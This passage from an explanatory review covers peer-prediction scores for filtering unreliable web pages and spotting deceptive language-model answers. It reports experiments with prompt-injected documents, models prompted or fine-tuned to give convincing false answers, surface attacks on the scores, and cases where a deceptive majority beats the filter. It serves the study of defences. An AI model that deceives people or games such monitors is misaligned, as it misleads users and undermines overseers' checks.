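2. The model reads every page and records whether the page supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no stance.
3. A program scores the page by how often its stances match those of the other pages, minus the matches expected by chance.
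4. The program drops every page that scores below a threshold, and the model writes a new summary from the rest.

For page i and another page j, the score over K claims is:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\Big[\mathbb{1}(r_{ik}=r_{jk})-\mathbb{1}(r_{i\ell}=r_{jm})\Big]$$

Here r is a page's stance on a claim, and ℓ and m are two different claims that the program picks by shuffling the list. A match counts only if both pages take a stance. The page's final score is the average over all its peers.

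This applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task approach to text. If every page takes a stance on every claim, the expected score is twice the covariance between the two pages' stances. Unlike Kong's determinant score, TTS keeps the sign of the covariance, so a page that is wrong on every claim gets a negative score when compared with an accurate peer.

### A worked example

Suppose three reliable pages say a bridge opened in 1932, is 500 metres long and cost £2 million. A fourth page says 1935, 450 metres and £3 million. To test one of the reliable pages, the model summarises the other three. If the summary includes both versions of each fact, it contains six claims, three true and three false.

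The reliable page supports the true claims and contradicts the false ones. It agrees with each reliable peer on all six claims. Its verdict on one random claim would match the peer's verdict on a different one 40% of the time, so it earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 from each reliable peer. It never agrees with the unreliable page on the same claim, but their verdicts on different claims would match 60% of the time, so it earns 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 from that page. Its average score across its peers is 0.2.

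The claims for testing the unreliable page come only from the three reliable pages, so they are all true. The peers support every claim and the unreliable page contradicts them all, so it never matches a peer on the same claim or on different claims, and it scores 0. With the threshold of 0.06 that Jiang and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the program drops this page and keeps the other three.

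A majority vote would also have identified the unreliable page here, so the example shows how a peer score can work on prose, but not that it works better than a vote.

### What the score guarantees

If every page takes a stance on every claim, the expected score for pages i and j is:

$$2\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\eta_i\,\eta_j$$

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and η measures how informative a page is: its chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one. A page that supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has an η of 0.6. Misreporting lowers η, so a page's author maximises the expected score by reporting honestly, provided the other pages are informative on average and errors are independent given the truth.

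But authors care whether their page appears in the summary, which depends on passing the threshold. Jiang and colleagues prove that, as the number of claims grows without limit, honest reporting does at least as well as any other strategy and strictly better than ignoring the evidence. They also describe a version in which a page's chance of inclusion rises in proportion to its score. Honesty is then strictly dominant with as few as three claims, if inclusion is worth the effort of checking facts.

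They write that a moderately large number of claims is enough for the threshold version, but their bound can require thousands. It limits the chance that an honest page falls below the threshold to e^(−2KΔ²/9), where K is the number of claims and Δ is the gap between the page's expected score and the threshold. If the expected score is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.06, bringing this limit down to 5% takes about 8,400 claims. The bound covers the worst case, so the method may work with far fewer claims, but only experiments can show whether it does.

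Like PEG's payment, the score also needs a mix of true and false claims. Two pages that are each right 80% of the time score 0.18 against each other when half of the claims are true, but only 0.034, which is below the threshold, when 95% are true. If all the pages in a search were reliable, the program could therefore drop them all, so a search engine would need a rule for that case.

### How well the filter works

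Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on about 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers topics such as news, drugs and sports records. For each question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote seven documents. Four paraphrased the reference answer, one gave the right answer with little detail, one made a false answer look authoritative, and one combined a false answer with a prompt injection. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, handled the summaries and the filtering.

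The baselines were a summary of all seven documents, a summary whose prompt asked for majority claims only, and a summary rewritten from the claims that most documents supported. Answer accuracy is the percentage of summaries that gave the right answer, as judged by a model that compared them with the answer key. Precision is the percentage of a summary's claims that the reference text supported.

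| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy | Precision | ClashEval: accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of all documents | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.6 | 49.3 |
| Prompt for majority claims | 27.5 | 43.4 | 30.2 | 58.7 |
| Majority-supported claims | 38.6 | 50.1 | 38.4 | 63.6 |
| TTS | 72.3 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 86.2 |

These gains are large, but it's unclear how much of them comes from the peer score. Five of the seven documents gave the right answer, so counting the documents' answers should have worked well. All three baselines start with a model reading every document at once, including the prompt injection. If the draft follows the injection, it may never state the right answer, and filtering the draft's claims can't restore it. TTS removes whole documents before writing the final summary, which might help a great deal even if the documents were scored by a simple majority rule.

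Jiang and colleagues report that comparison only for a special attack, in which they replaced most of the truthful documents with four that contradicted every claim. A majority rule gave the four documents an average score of 0.93 to 0.94 and the truthful documents negative scores, and only 9.5% of its summaries were correct. TTS gave the four documents scores below 0.001, and 74.2% of its summaries were correct.

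This is an advantage over a vote, although subtracting chance agreement was designed to stop this kind of attack. Jiang and colleagues also lowered the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test. The truthful documents averaged about 0.03, so most would probably have failed at the old threshold. A suitable threshold depends on the mix of documents, and someone without labelled examples would have to guess it.

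A smaller test used conflicting real web pages and added a prompt injection to one inaccurate page per question. TTS answered 65.9% of the questions correctly, against 46.3% for the best baseline. Jiang and colleagues had 43 usable questions, but these percentages match a total of 41, which makes the difference eight questions. The injected page scored 0.021 on average. The other inaccurate page scored 0.047, almost as high as the lowest-scoring truthful page at 0.049.

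The main experiments also chose claims more cheaply, by splitting the documents into two random groups and testing each group on claims from the other. In the bridge example, a reliable page grouped with the unreliable one would be tested only on true claims and score 0, so the program would drop both pages. Even with this shortcut, a query with seven documents costs about seven cents, mostly because the model checks every document against every claim.

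### Predicting another model's answer

Qiu and colleagues score whole answers without splitting them into claims. Their method gives three roles to language models. The source's answer is the one being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a model that tries to predict the target's answer. The source earns a high score if reading its answer makes the target's answer easier for the expert to predict:

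$$S_s=\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\Big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\Big]$$

A_s and A_t are the answers of source s and target t, and Pr_j is the probability that expert j assigns. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the source's answer and 1 in 100 with it. The source's score is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the source's answer is misleading and the probability instead falls to 1 in 2,000, the score is about −0.7.

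The expert's prompt shows three earlier questions with the answers of both models, called "Alice" and "Bob", and then a new question with Alice's answer. The program measures the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, including the reasoning, so the expert doesn't have to judge which answer is right. This requires token probabilities from the expert, but only text from the models being scored.

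If the expert's probabilities are accurate, an honest source's average score from each target is the Shannon mutual information between the source's and the target's answers. The expert supplies the probabilities, so the method doesn't have to estimate them from a fixed number of labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. With different priors, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when the groups of models and experts are large and varied. Both results are weaker than dominance, which would make honesty the best strategy whatever the other models did.

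The experiments used 37,079 questions from tests including MATH, MMLU and ARC, rewritten to require free-form answers. With Mistral 7B as the expert, larger Llama 3.1 models tended to score higher, across sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But the correlation between average score and average accuracy ranged from 0.80 across mathematics topics to about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Hallucination is often a failure to recall facts, so the negative correlation in general knowledge suggests that the score may not detect it well.

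### Deceptive models and weak experts

To test resistance to deception, Qiu and colleagues had the same model answer honestly under one prompt and give convincing false answers under another. The answering models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 135 million to 7 billion. As a baseline, a judge model the same size as the expert rated each answer from 1 to 10.

The judge's ratings were worse than random guessing at identifying honest answers when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The peer score became more reliable as this gap widened, and worked well even when the answering model was more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert gains little from the source's answer if it can solve the question itself, whereas a weak expert has to rely on that answer, so honest answers help it more and deceptive answers harm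 it more. They found the same pattern with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

The pattern looks less regular in another experiment, where Qiu and colleagues measured how often an honest answer outscored a deceptive one from the same model, for 36 pairings of expert and answering model. The rates ranged from 44% to 81%, where 50% is chance. SmolLM-360M, the smallest expert tested, averaged 70%, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74% and Qwen2.5-3B only 58%. A small expert is therefore not always better. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers, which requires some labels.

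Detecting deception also differs from detecting mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. They explain that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be small, which is true but doesn't account for the negative correlation.

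The best evidence that the score can track truth comes from an experiment that does use fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used 120,000 answer pairs to train it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. An expert with only 135 million parameters gave better results than a judge with 7 billion. However, three of the four models that supplied the answers were honest, which makes it less surprising that agreement pointed towards the truth. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also fine-tunes models, setting the size of each training update by how well models' answers predict one another, and reports higher accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

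### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a peer score that needs no token probabilities. They show a language model two responses, such as two summaries, and ask whether both came from the same document. Some pairs do, while others combine responses to different documents. If the model labels 80% of the matching pairs and 10% of the mismatched ones "same", the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A vague summary that could describe any document would score close to zero.

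This difference is a lower bound on a form of mutual information based on total variation distance, which *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) defines as the distance between the probabilities of real pairs and of independent ones:

$$I_{TV}(X;Y)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\big|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\big|$$

With two labels, this is exactly twice Kong's DMI. As with DMI, a model can't raise it by garbling its own response.

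Robertson and Koyejo tested the score on translations, summaries and peer reviews of scientific papers. They used about 30 sets of instructions per task, some for faithful work and others for distortion or minimal effort. They measured the area under the curve, here the chance that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response. The area was between 0.70 and 0.77 on nine of the ten datasets and 0.54, close to guessing, on the peer reviews.

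They also attacked the scores on one dataset of Reddit summaries by changing the case of some letters, altering the format, adding padding or inserting short codes. The abstract gives a range of 0.70 to 0.77 under attack, but the detailed results run from 0.71 to 0.76, and 0.77 is the value without an attack. The same language model acting as a judge scored 0.54 to 0.67 when given the original post and 0.46 to 0.51 without it.

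These attacks change only the surface of the text. Robertson and Koyejo did not test a model that packs its response with details from the document, useful or not, to make it more like its peers' responses. They acknowledge that this could raise the response's score and lower its quality.

A distorted summary can get a high peer score if it keeps enough of the original details. On news articles, summaries that the researchers had asked a model to turn into conspiracy theories averaged 0.62, almost the same as the 0.64 for summaries written by people. The judge did much worse when it couldn't see the article, giving the conspiracy theories 0.78 and the human summaries 0.12. The peer score did better here, but it can't replace fact-checking.

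### If most sources share an error

The three scores have different requirements, and a widely shared error affects each in its own way. PEG's determinant is included for comparison.

| Score | What it rewards | What it needs | Effect of a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEG's determinant | Labels that carry information about peers' labels | A batch of short labels | Judges that repeat the error can earn more |
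| Jiang and colleagues | Matching stances beyond chance | Several documents and a mixture of true and false claims | The accurate document can score lowest |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers that help predict other answers | An expert's token probabilities and earlier answers | Wrong answers help predict one another |
| Robertson and Koyejo | Details that reveal a common source | Text and a model to compare pairs | Shared false details can raise the score |

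In the bridge example, suppose three pages copied the wrong figures and only one has the right ones. The scores are then reversed, with each wrong page earning 0.2 and the accurate one earning 0, so the filter removes the only page with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues accept this limit. They write that if ten sources make a claim and one contradicts it, the sources' stances alone give no reason to side with the one.

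Qiu and colleagues' method can fail in the same way. Among four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with Mistral 7B as the expert, the scores favoured honest answers when one copy was deceptive, but favoured deceptive answers when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the scores still favoured honest answers when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Weaker experts also did better in a separate test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different developers. Similarity to the majority therefore doesn't explain all of the method's success. But these tests used models that had been told to lie. Models that share a misconception may be harder to detect, because their answers have the same reasoning as well as the same conclusion.

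Robertson and Koyejo's score depends less directly on the majority's opinion. An accurate summary that contradicts the others can still score well if it mentions the same people, places and events, but an inaccurate summary that mentions them may also lose little.

Jiang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to agreement with reputable sources, such as official documents or major news organisations. One trusted source could then outweigh several doubtful ones. The weights would have to come from outside the peer score, for example from a source's past accuracy, so someone would still have to check some of the answers.
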